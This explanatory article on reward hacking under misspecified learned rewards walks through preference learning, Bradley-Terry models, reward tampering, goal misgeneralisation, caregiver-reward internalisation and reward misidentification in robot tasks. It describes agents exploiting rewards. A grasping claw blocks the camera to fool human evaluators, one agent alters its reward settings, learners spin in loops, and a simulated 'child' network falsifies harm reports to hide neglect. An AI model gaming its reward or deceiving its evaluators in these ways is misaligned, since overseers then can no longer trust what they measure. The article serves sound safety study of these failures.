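# Reward hacking when a learned reward is misspecified

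## What does it mean to hack a learned reward?

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a program earns a high reward through behaviour its designers did not intend. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal, called the reward. For some tasks, designers write the reward by hand, as a formula or a game score. When success is easy to recognise but hard to define, they often train a second model to predict what a person would approve of, and use its output as the reward. Programs hack these learned rewards too, and one of the best-known cases comes from the work that popularised the method.

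In June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train agents from human choices. In the method described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an agent starts by acting at random in a simulated world. From time to time, a person watches two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. An algorithm fits a reward function to the choices so far, the agent trains on that function, and the process repeats with new clips. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time. The researchers had also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and they described the result as much less elegant.

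A robot being trained to grasp objects instead learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators judged from the screen, so the robot earned its reward without grasping anything. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. The error came from people misinterpreting accurate footage, not from a badly written formula, and training led the robot to behavior that exploited their mistake.

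### States, policies and returns

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, illustrates reinforcement learning with a home robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot is the agent. At each step, the world is in some state (where the robot and the mug are), and the agent takes an action. The world then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that might be positive when the mug gets closer to the sink and negative when it breaks. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each situation, often with some randomness.

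A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of such a task. It lists the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the probabilities of the starting states, the reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. The discounted return of one run through the task is

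$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds $0.9^3$, or about 0.73, to the return. The value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is its average return, and training searches for policies with a higher value. The designer's intention enters this set-up only through the reward function. If that function rewards putting a claw in front of a camera, a policy that does so is good by every measure in the mathematics.

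### Two ways to learn a reward

The simpler method is regression on scores. A person gives each piece of behaviour $x_i$ a score $y_i$, and a model $\hat r$ learns to predict the scores, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors $(\hat r(x_i) - y_i)^2$. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests a similar method for tasks where careful evaluation is impractical to repeat often. It trains a predictor on the episodes that have a score, then uses it to estimate the reward for the others. The scores are the weak point of this approach, since *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that people calibrate them poorly, disagree with one another, and score differently depending on the order in which they see the examples.

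Pairwise preferences ask for less. In the technical paper behind the 2017 work, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of one to two seconds each and asked which was better. To turn choices into rewards they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Let $\hat R(A)$ be the total reward that the model predicts over clip A. The predicted probability that the person prefers A to B is

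$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}}$$

Suppose the model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The formula predicts that the person picks A about 73% of the time. With totals of 4 and 1, it predicts 95%. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty is $-\log P$ of the choice the person made, so with totals of 2 and 1 it is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. Many votes for B would shrink the gap between the totals and then reverse it. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 102 and 101 also give 73%, just as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who wins. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers are random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. Under that assumption, no prediction goes above 95%.

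They tested the two methods with a program in place of the human, so neither the scores nor the comparisons contained human error. On simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better than regression on the exact scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that regression was difficult. On Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards to little more than a sign, neither method was consistently better.

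Comparisons discard information. Casper and colleagues give an example in which behaviour A is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Behaviour B is worth 10, but the evaluator notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise judges it to be worth nothing. B's judged value still averages 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to them will give A about 0.4 more reward than B, so an agent that maximises this reward will always choose A.

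### True reward, proxy reward and the space between

The true reward expresses what the designer wants. In experiments, the researchers usually know it and hide it from the agent. Christiano and colleagues withheld the Atari score during training and used it afterwards to judge the result. The proxy reward is whatever the agent trains on, whether hand-written or learned. A misspecified reward is a proxy that differs from the true reward on some behaviour the agent could show. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does worse by the true reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the terms in a similar way. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) starts from a similar idea and then defines reward hacking formally in terms of pairs of policies.

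A misspecified reward does not necessarily lead to a hack. The evaluators' judgement of depth was unreliable before the claw moved into the line of sight, and it would have stayed harmless if the search had never found that position. Hacking also does not require a motive, though the word may suggest one.

Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law. A measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. Amodei and colleagues illustrate this with an office-cleaning robot. Under ordinary conditions the robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, so bleach use seems a fair measure of its work. Once its reward depends on bleach use, the robot pours bleach down the drain. Dharna and colleagues describe a real case from a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack. Winning is so rare that a reward for winning alone would teach an agent nothing, so entrants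 commonly trained their agents on the game score. Many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

A learned reward can differ from the goal for two reasons. The person's feedback may not reflect what they want, and the reward model may not capture what the feedback implies. The claw is a case of bad feedback, because a reward model that reproduced the evaluators' choices perfectly would still have rewarded blocking the view. People can also give bad feedback without a confusing camera angle. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

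The clearest example of a reward model failing to capture good feedback comes from the video game Pong. Christiano and colleagues ran a version of their method in which all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. A program supplied the answers by looking up the true game reward, so the feedback contained no mistakes. Some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. As a policy improves during training, it reaches situations that its early, clumsy play never produced. The reward model was trained only on comparisons from that early play, and had captured only part of the true reward. Researchers call this kind of change between the situations a model was trained on and those it is later used in a distribution shift.

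The two faults need different repairs. Fresh comparisons throughout training helped in Pong. They would not have helped with the claw, because the 2017 loop was already designed to keep collecting them, and every new answer based on the same camera view would have reinforced the mistake. White lines on the floor would not help a reward model that was never trained on a good rally. The two faults are easy to confuse. Skalse and colleagues mention the claw as a case of fooling the reward model, but in OpenAI's own account it fooled the people judging it.

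### Hacking, failing and tampering

We can sort training outcomes by whether each reward rises or falls as the policy changes. In the table, only the blocked view comes from the record; the other three cells are invented to match it.

| | True reward rises | True reward falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy reward rises** | Intended learning: the claw closes on the object, and the evaluators approve | Reward hacking: the claw blocks the view, and the evaluators approve |
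| **Proxy reward falls** | Unrewarded improvement: the claw grips the object out of the camera's sight, and the evaluators disapprove | Failure to learn: the arm flails, and the evaluators disapprove |

Designers can see when an agent fails to learn because the reward they monitor goes down, but reward hacking makes that reward go up, just as real success does. This matters most for learned rewards, because people use them when they have no true reward to plot for comparison. Without the true reward, they can't tell the two cells in the top row apart. A single run can also move from one cell to the other if both rewards rise together at first and the true reward then drops.

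A poor final result does not prove that an agent hacked its reward either. On the Atari game Qbert, agents that learned from real human feedback never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to judge, but a low score alone cannot show whether the agent was maximising a bad reward or failing to maximise a decent one. Even the Pong rallies are hard to classify. Never losing a point is better than losing all of them, so compared with a beginner the agent improved on both the learned reward and the game score. It was hacking only if its reward model gave a higher reward to the endless rally than to winning play.

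Reward tampering is a narrower term than reward hacking. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use it for an agent that interferes with the process that produces its reward, not for one that merely exploits a badly chosen reward function. In their example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the user wants only diamonds. Two settings determine whether a rock and a diamond each count as +1 or −1, and the agent can change each setting by stepping on its tile. The settings initially favour rocks, but visiting the user's tile corrects them. The best policy for an ordinary reinforcement learner is to skip the correction, step on the tiles until both settings are +1, and push everything into the goal area. With one rock and one diamond there, the altered reward function gives 2, while the intended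 one gives 0.

Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and find the distinction somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other behaviour. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of tampering depends on which part of the environment one treats as the reward function. The distinction is even less clear for learned rewards. The claw left the camera and the software alone, which is a reason to call its behaviour ordinary reward hacking. But it changed what the evaluators could see, and Everitt and colleagues count inappropriate influence on the information that reaches the reward function as one of two kinds of tampering. Most people classify the claw's behaviour as reward hacking, which seems right, but it is close to tampering.

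Goal misgeneralisation differs from both in that the reward was right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin lay at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go right. In the new levels it earned little reward on the same function it had trained on, which puts it in the bottom right cell of the table with the flailing arm. Unlike the flailing arm, it was competent. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, make competence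 part of the definition. The system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and must behave as though it were pursuing some other goal. The fix also differs, because the reward function doesn't need correcting. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Outside a game, it can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. Shah and colleagues include OpenAI's language model InstructGPT among their examples because it gave informative answers even when these were harmful. Ngo and colleagues call this example speculative. Settling the question would require knowing whether the reward in training had already favoured such answers. If it had, the model simply learned the behaviour that was rewarded.

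The word "misgeneralisation" can be ambiguous here, because policies and reward models can both generalise badly. Casper and colleagues distinguish the two. A policy can fail in a new situation even if every reward it received in training was correct, as in CoinRun. The same can happen to a reward model trained only on correct labels, as in Pong, and the policy then learns from wrong rewards, which better policy training will not fix. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that plans with its own reward model, choosing among imagined futures by their predicted reward. If that reward model is systematically biased, a more accurate world model can make the agent's behaviour worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. They count this as goal misgeneralisation because the reward model is part of the agent. If the same model were outside the agent and supplied the reward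 for training, the problem would usually be called a misspecified reward. Both descriptions fit a learner that has to continue with an unfinished copy of its caregiver's reward after the caregiver has left the room.

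## What happens when an agent is left alone with a half-learned copy of its caregiver's reward?

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) asks how behaviour learned through social reward can continue after the person who gave the reward is gone. For example, a child praised for putting toys away may still do so years later with nobody watching. In the paper's small simulation, a caregiver rewards an artificial learner for a while and then leaves. From then on, the learner's reward comes from a model that has been learning to predict the caregiver's rewards. The learner carries on as before if this model is good, but if the model has seen only a twelfth of the data, the learner collects more and more internal reward while doing less and less of what the caregiver wanted.

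### Why the behaviour stops when the praise stops

At each step, the learner in this simulation receives a total reward, or utility, of

$$U = R_e + P \cdot R_s + (1 - P) \cdot R_i$$

$R_e$ is the reward from the environment, here the cost of moving. $R_s$ is the social reward the caregiver gives for that step. $P$ is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterward. $R_i$ is the internal reward, which comes from a network that Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call the internal social reward (ISR) model. The learner never gets $R_s$ and $R_i$ at once, because one of them is always multiplied by zero.

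The world is a 5×5 grid, and an episode lasts 20 steps. The learner can turn or move forward, and each forward move carries a penalty of 0.045. The caregiver gives a reward of 0.4 when the learner reaches a green square, which has no other value. The learner trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that shifts the policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. The caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes, but training continues.

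When the caregiver is present, a trip to a green square four moves away brings a penalty of 0.18 and a reward of 0.4, for a net reward of 0.22. Even an eight-move trip, from corner to corner of an open grid, would net 0.04. After the caregiver leaves, the four-move trip brings the same penalty and no reward, while standing still brings no penalty. A learner with no internal reward therefore does best by giving up on the green square, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's baseline learner did so, with its visits dropping sharply.

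The learner correctly learned that walking to the square no longer brought reward, so it would be misleading to call this forgetting. Freezing the policy when the caregiver left would have preserved the behaviour, but a frozen policy can't adjust to anything new. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner take on the harder problem of a learner that has to keep learning without unlearning what the caregiver taught it.

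### A model that stands in for the caregiver

The ISR model uses regression to train a network to predict the caregiver's rewards. Once the caregiver leaves, the network's prediction becomes $R_i$, and PPO trains the policy on it.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner balanced the training batches between rewarded and unrewarded steps. To see why this helps, suppose only one step in a hundred ends on the green square. A network that always predicts zero would have an average squared error of just 0.0016, even though it would be useless as a substitute caregiver. On a balanced batch, its error would be 0.08. In principle, though, balancing has a drawback. A network that can't yet tell two situations apart predicts their average reward, which is 0.2 in a balanced batch instead of 0.004. An unfinished model will therefore tend to overestimate the reward in ambiguous situations.

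With the full data, the ISR model worked. The learner kept reaching the green square after the caregiver left, even though it no longer received external rewards.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then tested whether the learner could still use the value in harder grids. The caregiver had taught it in grids with one obstacle, and after the caregiver left, the learner faced five. The added obstacles may block a memorised route. The learned reward transfers more easily because the learner still gets 0.4 for reaching the green square, which PPO can use to learn a new route. The paper also reports that in a world with more than one agent, a learner can internalise prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that benefits someone else.

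A learner that only repeated old habits would be clumsy in a new grid, whereas one that optimises a learned reward will work out new ways of earning it. This makes learning a reward more attractive than copying behaviour, but it also makes a faulty copy of the reward dangerous, because the agent will find new ways of earning the wrong reward too.

### One-twelfth of the data

In one run, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave the ISR model only a twelfth of the data and then removed the caregiver. As the learner trained on this model, its internal reward rose, but it reached fewer goals and began walking in loops.

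This is reward hacking by the definition used so far, and an unusually clean case of it. The caregiver's rule is simple and the researchers know it exactly, so they can plot the true result next to the internal reward and see the two diverge. The feedback was correct, and the only error was in the network's model of it, as with the Pong agents that learned to rally forever.

A small calculation shows how little has to go wrong. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from the experiment. Suppose a competent learner reaches the green square four times in an episode and makes 16 forward moves along the way. It earns

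$$4 \times 0.4 - 16 \times 0.045 = 1.60 - 0.72 = 0.88$$

Spread over 20 steps, that is 0.044 per step. Now suppose the ISR model's only error is to predict a small positive reward for turning on the spot, which carries no penalty. If this mistaken bonus is above 0.044, a learner that spins for the whole episode collects more reward than one that seeks the goal. An error of 11% of the goal reward is enough, provided that the learner can collect it at every step. Discounting would lower this threshold slightly, since the goal-seeker incurs penalties for moving before it receives the goal reward.

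Walking in loops needs a larger error than spinning, because the learner incurs a penalty for walking. The smallest circuit takes eight steps, four forward and four turning, with a total penalty of 0.18, or 0.0225 per step. The mistaken rewards along the circuit would have to average just under 0.067 per step to beat the goal-seeker. Mistaking one ordinary square for the green one would not be enough if the learner crossed it once per circuit, because that would yield 0.22 after penalties, or about 0.028 per step. Several smaller errors along the route could be enough.

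Underestimates of reward do much less damage than overestimates. If the ISR model predicts too little reward for turning on the spot, the learner has one more reason not to spin, and the mistake goes unnoticed. PPO seeks the highest predicted reward, so it tends to find the model's overestimates. Even if the model's errors average out to zero over the grid, the learner can still spend all its time exploiting the largest overestimate.

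The formula for $U$ creates a further difficulty. While the caregiver is present, $1 - P$ is zero, so the internal reward has no influence on behaviour. Its mistakes affect behaviour only once the caregiver has left and can no longer correct them. The training data come from a learner that was pursuing the caregiver's reward and had little reason to walk in circles. The ISR model causes the loops, so they become common only after data collection has ended.

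Internal rewards can cause trouble even when they aren't learned from a caregiver. Programmers often add exploration bonuses to games where the real reward is rare, so that the agent has a reason to try new things. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) studied three such bonuses in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds that includes Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's environment. They describe the same risk, that the agent pursues the added reward at the expense of playing the game, and say that its extent is largely unknown. Unlike an exploration bonus, which designers know isn't the goal, the ISR model is supposed to be the goal, so the learner has nothing better to fall back on.

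### When is a learner ready?

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner report that each doubling of the data cut the ISR model's squared error about tenfold. They call this trend exponential, but it is a power law. In an exponential decline, each additional batch of, say, a thousand examples would cut the error by the same factor. Here the data have to double each time:

$$\text{error} \propto N^{-\log_2 10} \approx N^{-3.3}$$

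Cutting the data to a twelfth undoes about 3.585 doublings, since $2^{3.585}$ is roughly 12. If the trend holds over that range, the squared error grows by a factor of $10^{3.585}$, or about 3,800. The typical error grows by the square root of that factor, or about 62 times.

This curve is very steep. When a model only has to average out random noise, doubling the data halves the squared error, so a twelfth of the data would make the error 12 times larger rather than 3,800 times. Steeper curves are possible here because the caregiver is perfectly consistent, so the network has hardly anything left to learn once it has picked out the green square. Human feedback is rarely this consistent, and I would not expect a human caregiver's praise to follow the same curve.

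The trend also has a ceiling. A network that has learned only the average predicts 0.2 for everything, which gives a squared error of 0.04 on a balanced batch. The table is an invented example that starts from that worst case at a twelfth of the data and applies the tenfold rule. It assumes that the typical error appears as a mistaken bonus for turning on the spot, where any bonus above 0.044 makes turning more rewarding than reaching the goal.

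| Share of the data | Squared error | Typical error | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 0.04 | 0.2 | Turning on the spot |
| 1/6 | 0.004 | 0.063 | Turning on the spot |
| 1/3 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | Seeking the goal |
| 2/3 | 0.00004 | 0.006 | Seeking the goal |

This affects when the caregiver can leave. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner propose a marginal rule, like the one economists use to decide when a factory should stop hiring. Under this rule, a learner is ready for independence when the benefit of a little more care would be worth less than the time and attention it takes. At some point, the ISR model is good enough that another hundred episodes of feedback would barely improve it.

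The rule is sensible if the benefits of care shrink steadily, but in the table they do not. Doubling the data from a twelfth to a sixth removes 90% of the squared error but does not change the learner's behaviour, because the learned reward still favours spinning. The next doubling removes far less error in absolute terms but fixes the problem. A caregiver who judged by goals reached might give up after the first doubling because they had seen no benefit, and one who judged by squared error would think most of the work was done. To apply the rule, the caregiver needs to estimate how the learner will behave alone after more than one small step of extra teaching.

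That estimate is hard to get while the caregiver is still present. Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Computational Principles of Caregiving*, defines caring actions as those that maximise the learner's utility later, when it must act on its own. He notes that a caregiver cannot optimise this utility directly, so must allow increasing levels of autonomy. In the grid, that could mean setting $P$ to zero for a few episodes while someone still watches, so that they would notice at once if the learner started to spin.

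In *Preparing a learner for an independent future*, Sundar, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) modelled a caregiver who plans ahead for a learner with incomplete knowledge, and compared the model with human judgements. Participants preferred improving the learner's knowledge to completing the immediate task efficiently, but only when the knowledge would be useful later. This supports the idea that caregivers plan for their own absence, but doesn't show whether they can recognise a learner whose values are only half formed.

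### Rewarding a step on the way

More data would have fixed the looping learner's problem, but Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also describe a failure that more data would not fix. In their thought experiment, a caregiver wants the learner to achieve some result and rewards it for moving a boulder because doing so helps. An ISR model that fits this feedback perfectly will treat moving the boulder as the goal. Once the caregiver has gone, the learner has a reason to move boulders whether or not this helps anyone. In the simulation, the caregiver rewarded only the outcome.

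Real teachers often reward individual steps. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes a dog called Fido whose owner wants him to walk along a path to the house. She gives him a biscuit each time he moves towards the door. If Fido takes a biscuit to mean "that was right", he will soon learn the route. But if he only wants biscuits, he does best by walking back and forth along the path and never going in.

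To put numbers on it, let every step towards the house earn 1, let every step away earn 0, and let entering the house earn 1 and end the walk. Fido is standing at the door. Going in is worth 1. Pacing back and forth forever is worth

$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, that comes to about 4.7, so he paces.

Ho and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs on a task like this, and 36 of 39 gave feedback containing at least one such profitable loop. One six-step circuit, which led the dog off the path and back to where it had started, earned an average of +1.20, though a single response could be worth at most 1. Many participants praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking the wrong way. Most also understood what the dog would prefer, saying that it would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises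 than nothing.

The participants were using rewards to communicate, but an ISR model trained by squared error copies only the size of each reward, and PPO then maximises the total. Feedback that would teach a learner who understood its purpose can therefore teach this agent to walk in circles. The loops would look much like those in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's undertrained run, but they would come from an accurate copy of misleading feedback rather than a half-learned one.

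Teachers adjust their feedback as a learner improves. In an earlier report on this research, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had 37 people train a single dog over eight simulated days. Rewards for correct steps declined as the dog got better, and some teachers seemed to be weaning it off them. Weaning reduced the total reward for the same circuit, but on the last day it still averaged +0.67, and 24 of the 37 teachers still gave it a positive total. Weaning would also cause errors in an ISR model that treated every response as a fixed reward, since the same correct step would earn less on day seven than on day three.

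Heavier discounting is another way to break the loop. In the Fido example, going in is worth more than pacing when the discount factor is below about 0.62. Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) identified this loop as the "positive circuits" problem, traced it to people's bias towards giving positive reward, and found that agents needed to discount human reward heavily in tasks with a goal and an end. But a learner that discounted heavily would do badly in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid. With a discount factor of 0.5, a green square four moves away is worth 0.05 at the outset and the penalty for walking there is about 0.08, so the learner would stay where it was even with a perfect ISR model.

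### What the caregiver gets wrong

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner demonstrated this failure in one toy environment, at one level of undertraining. The result shows that a half-learned reward can turn a competent learner into one that hacks its reward, but not how often this happens or how undertrained the reward must be. Their caregiver is also never wrong about what deserves a reward.

*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops that last assumption. It models social feedback as coming from several evaluators, each of whom may add a systematic bias to the true reward as well as random noise. Averaging over more feedback removes the noise but not the bias. Some evaluators are sycophantic, meaning they reward whatever the agent already tends to do. Such a caregiver would be a poor source for an ISR model, because the learner would come to value its own early habits, and more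 data would only make its copy of the caregiver's biased reward more exact.

*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) applies the same basic design to data from real caregivers. It fits reward models to recorded conversations between children and the adults looking after them. Each model is trained with squared error to predict one aspect of the adult's response to what the child has just said. The study then freezes each model and uses it to train a child-like language model with PPO. As in the grid, the reward model is not corrected further once the policy starts to optimise it.

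In the preprint *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) examines what should happen after the caregiver leaves. Balogh takes up Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI systems should care for people as a mother cares for her child, and asks how a machine could first learn to care. A "mother" network trains a "child" network in a small world where people get thirsty and the child can either bring them water or get on with its own task. In one experiment, the mother's rule was too cautious in one place and incomplete in another. A child with a frozen copy of her judgement kept both faults, while one that went on learning from what happened to the thirsty people corrected both. When the child's own reward could also alter its judgement, it corrected the excessive caution but exploited the gap in four runs out of five. Letting a learner revise its standard after the caregiver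 has gone can therefore help or hurt, depending on what it learns from.

Balogh also gave the child a way to hide its neglect. A child that learned from reports of people's condition, which it could falsify, hid its neglect on almost every step. It caused 22 times the unavoidable harm, while the reported harm was zero. A child that learned from people's actual condition caused only the unavoidable harm. The experiment used a tiny world with known rules, and the second child was given a correct definition of harm, so the result offers little evidence about how to obtain one.

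Even a perfect ISR model is only one term in a sum. If the penalty for each forward move in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid were above 0.1 instead of 0.045, the penalties for a four-move trip to the green square would outweigh its reward, and the learner would stop making the trip. Balogh shows that a fixed penalty for neglecting someone has the same weakness, because a large enough reward for the child's own task will always outweigh it. Balogh's alternative is a veto that rules out unacceptable actions before the child compares rewards. But a veto works only where the learned judgement is correct. When Balogh trained the mother on the child's current behaviour alone, her error on that behaviour was about one in a million, but over all the situations and actions in the world it was between 13% and 27%.

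## How can a learned reward pass its tests and still be wrong?

Balogh's mother network would have passed almost any test that used the child's current behaviour, despite its large errors on other behaviour. The usual test of a reward model has the same weakness. Researchers train the model on part of the feedback and check how often it agrees with the rest. Both parts concern the same kind of behaviour, so a good result is little evidence that the model is accurate on any other kind.

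In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward misidentification, in which a learned reward does well on held-out data but a policy trained on it scores poorly on the true reward. Unlike an undertrained ISR model, which still makes large prediction errors that a test could catch, a misidentified reward appears fully trained.

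### How the spoon ends up behind the head

In one task, a simulated robot arm feeds a person with a spoon. Part of the true reward increases as the distance between the spoon and the mouth shrinks. In most of the recorded runs, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The reward model trained on these runs learned to reward the signed distance instead, which keeps rising as the spoon moves towards the mouth, past it and behind the head.

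The numbers below are invented and account only for distance. One unit is 10 cm, and positions in front of the mouth are negative.

| Where the spoon ends up | Position | True reward | Signed-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 10 cm in front | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 30 cm behind | +3 | −3 | +3 |

The two rewards are identical in front of the face. If a person compares a run that ends 10 cm away with one that ends 30 cm away, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the closer run an 88% chance of being preferred under either reward. No number of such comparisons can distinguish the two rewards, so a test made of more of them can't either.

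The network must output a reward for positions behind the head, even though the data barely constrain it there. Tien and colleagues found that their learned reward kept rising at a nearly constant rate where a correct one would have started to fall. This may be because a straight line is easier to learn than a function that rises until the mouth and then falls.

Training the policy then turns this harmless guess into a fault. While the spoon is in front of the face, both rewards increase as it moves towards the mouth, so the robot improves by either measure. The true reward peaks at the mouth, but the learned reward rises by another point if the spoon goes 10 cm further. The policy therefore learns to push the spoon past the mouth, into the region where the two rewards disagree.

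A few test runs that ended behind the head might not expose the mistake. Tien and colleagues built their test set from 60 runs, which make 1,770 pairs. If one of those runs ended behind the head and the learned reward got only the 59 pairs containing it wrong, its accuracy would still be 96.7%. The feeding reward in their main experiment scored 97.6%.

### Three robots and 52,326 comparisons

The other two tasks in the main experiment are Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, and a task in which a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded it with anywhere from none to all of its actions replaced by random ones, which gave runs of every quality. A program then compared the runs by their true reward, without mistakes. The largest data set paired 324 runs in every possible way,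 for 52,326 comparisons.

They fitted a reward network to these comparisons and trained a policy on it for a million steps. The table compares that policy with one trained on the true reward. Results are averaged over three random seeds (repeats with different random starting conditions), and each pair of numbers lists the learned-reward policy first.

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Learned reward earned | True reward earned | Success rate |
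|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, so it had learned something about the task. But high speed was very slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. The trained policy spun the arm faster than in any of those runs, and at such speeds the small increase in reward with speed added up to more than the reward for touching the target. The scratching robot moved the last section of its arm in circles near the itch without scratching it.

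A bad policy can also come from an optimiser that failed to find a good one. In that case, the good policy would have a higher learned reward than the bad one, and better training might find it. The column of learned rewards shows that the bad policy scored higher in all three tasks. Even a perfect optimiser would have rejected the good policy, so the fault is in the reward.

The same check gave a different result for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With the largest data set, the policy trained on the learned reward scored only 191 on that reward, while the expert scored 816. The learned reward was roughly right, but the optimiser had failed to maximise it. With only 780 comparisons, the learned reward was wrong. It scored its own policy at 1,608 and the expert at 1,101, although the expert was about twice as good by the true reward.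 Yet the policy trained on this worse reward did better on the true reward than the one trained with the largest data set, so someone looking only at the final scores would have blamed the wrong learned reward.

This test was missing for the Atari game Qbert. It needs a good policy to compare against, and people often use learned rewards because they don't have one. A handful of human demonstrations might work instead. If a reward model scores the demonstrations below the trained policy's behaviour, someone should look closely at that behaviour.

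More data of the same kind helped on some tasks but not others. As Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, success at feeding rose from 6% to 44% and then 60%, but success at scratching never exceeded 2%. In Reacher, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6% between the smallest and largest data sets, while the true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from three seeds, but test accuracy clearly did not reveal the drop in true reward.

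### What makes misidentification more likely

Irrelevant inputs can cause a reward model to learn the wrong reward. In the Reacher task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the arm's effort, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractors, the policy improved drastically, and the more of them they left in, the worse it did. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

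Missing inputs also caused failures. In a separate feeding comparison, a reward model that received every relevant input produced a policy that succeeded 97% of the time. Without information about the food, success dropped to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the information was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

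A reward model can fail even when its inputs contain all the information it needs. Scratching requires touching the right spot, moving between one contact and the next, and limiting the force. The model's inputs were sufficient to detect this, but it still failed, even with more data, a larger network and no distractors. Performance improved greatly once Tien and colleagues added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

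The experiments also simulated imperfect users. One chose between runs with Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better run, and mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs. Another gave no wrong answers but skipped any pair in which both runs were bad. Reward models trained on either user's answers matched or beat the test accuracy of those trained on a perfect user's answers, but led to far worse policies. Among the models trained on the first user's answers, some with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others that had trained on less data and reached 98.5%.

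The user who skipped bad pairs left out information about how bad behaviour differs from worse behaviour. An optimiser may need that information, even though leaving it out looks harmless. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that reward models for robots need data on bad behaviour. It reports that, on tasks involving tool use, three such models ranked pairs of runs as people did only 52% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, yet all three predicted high rewards.

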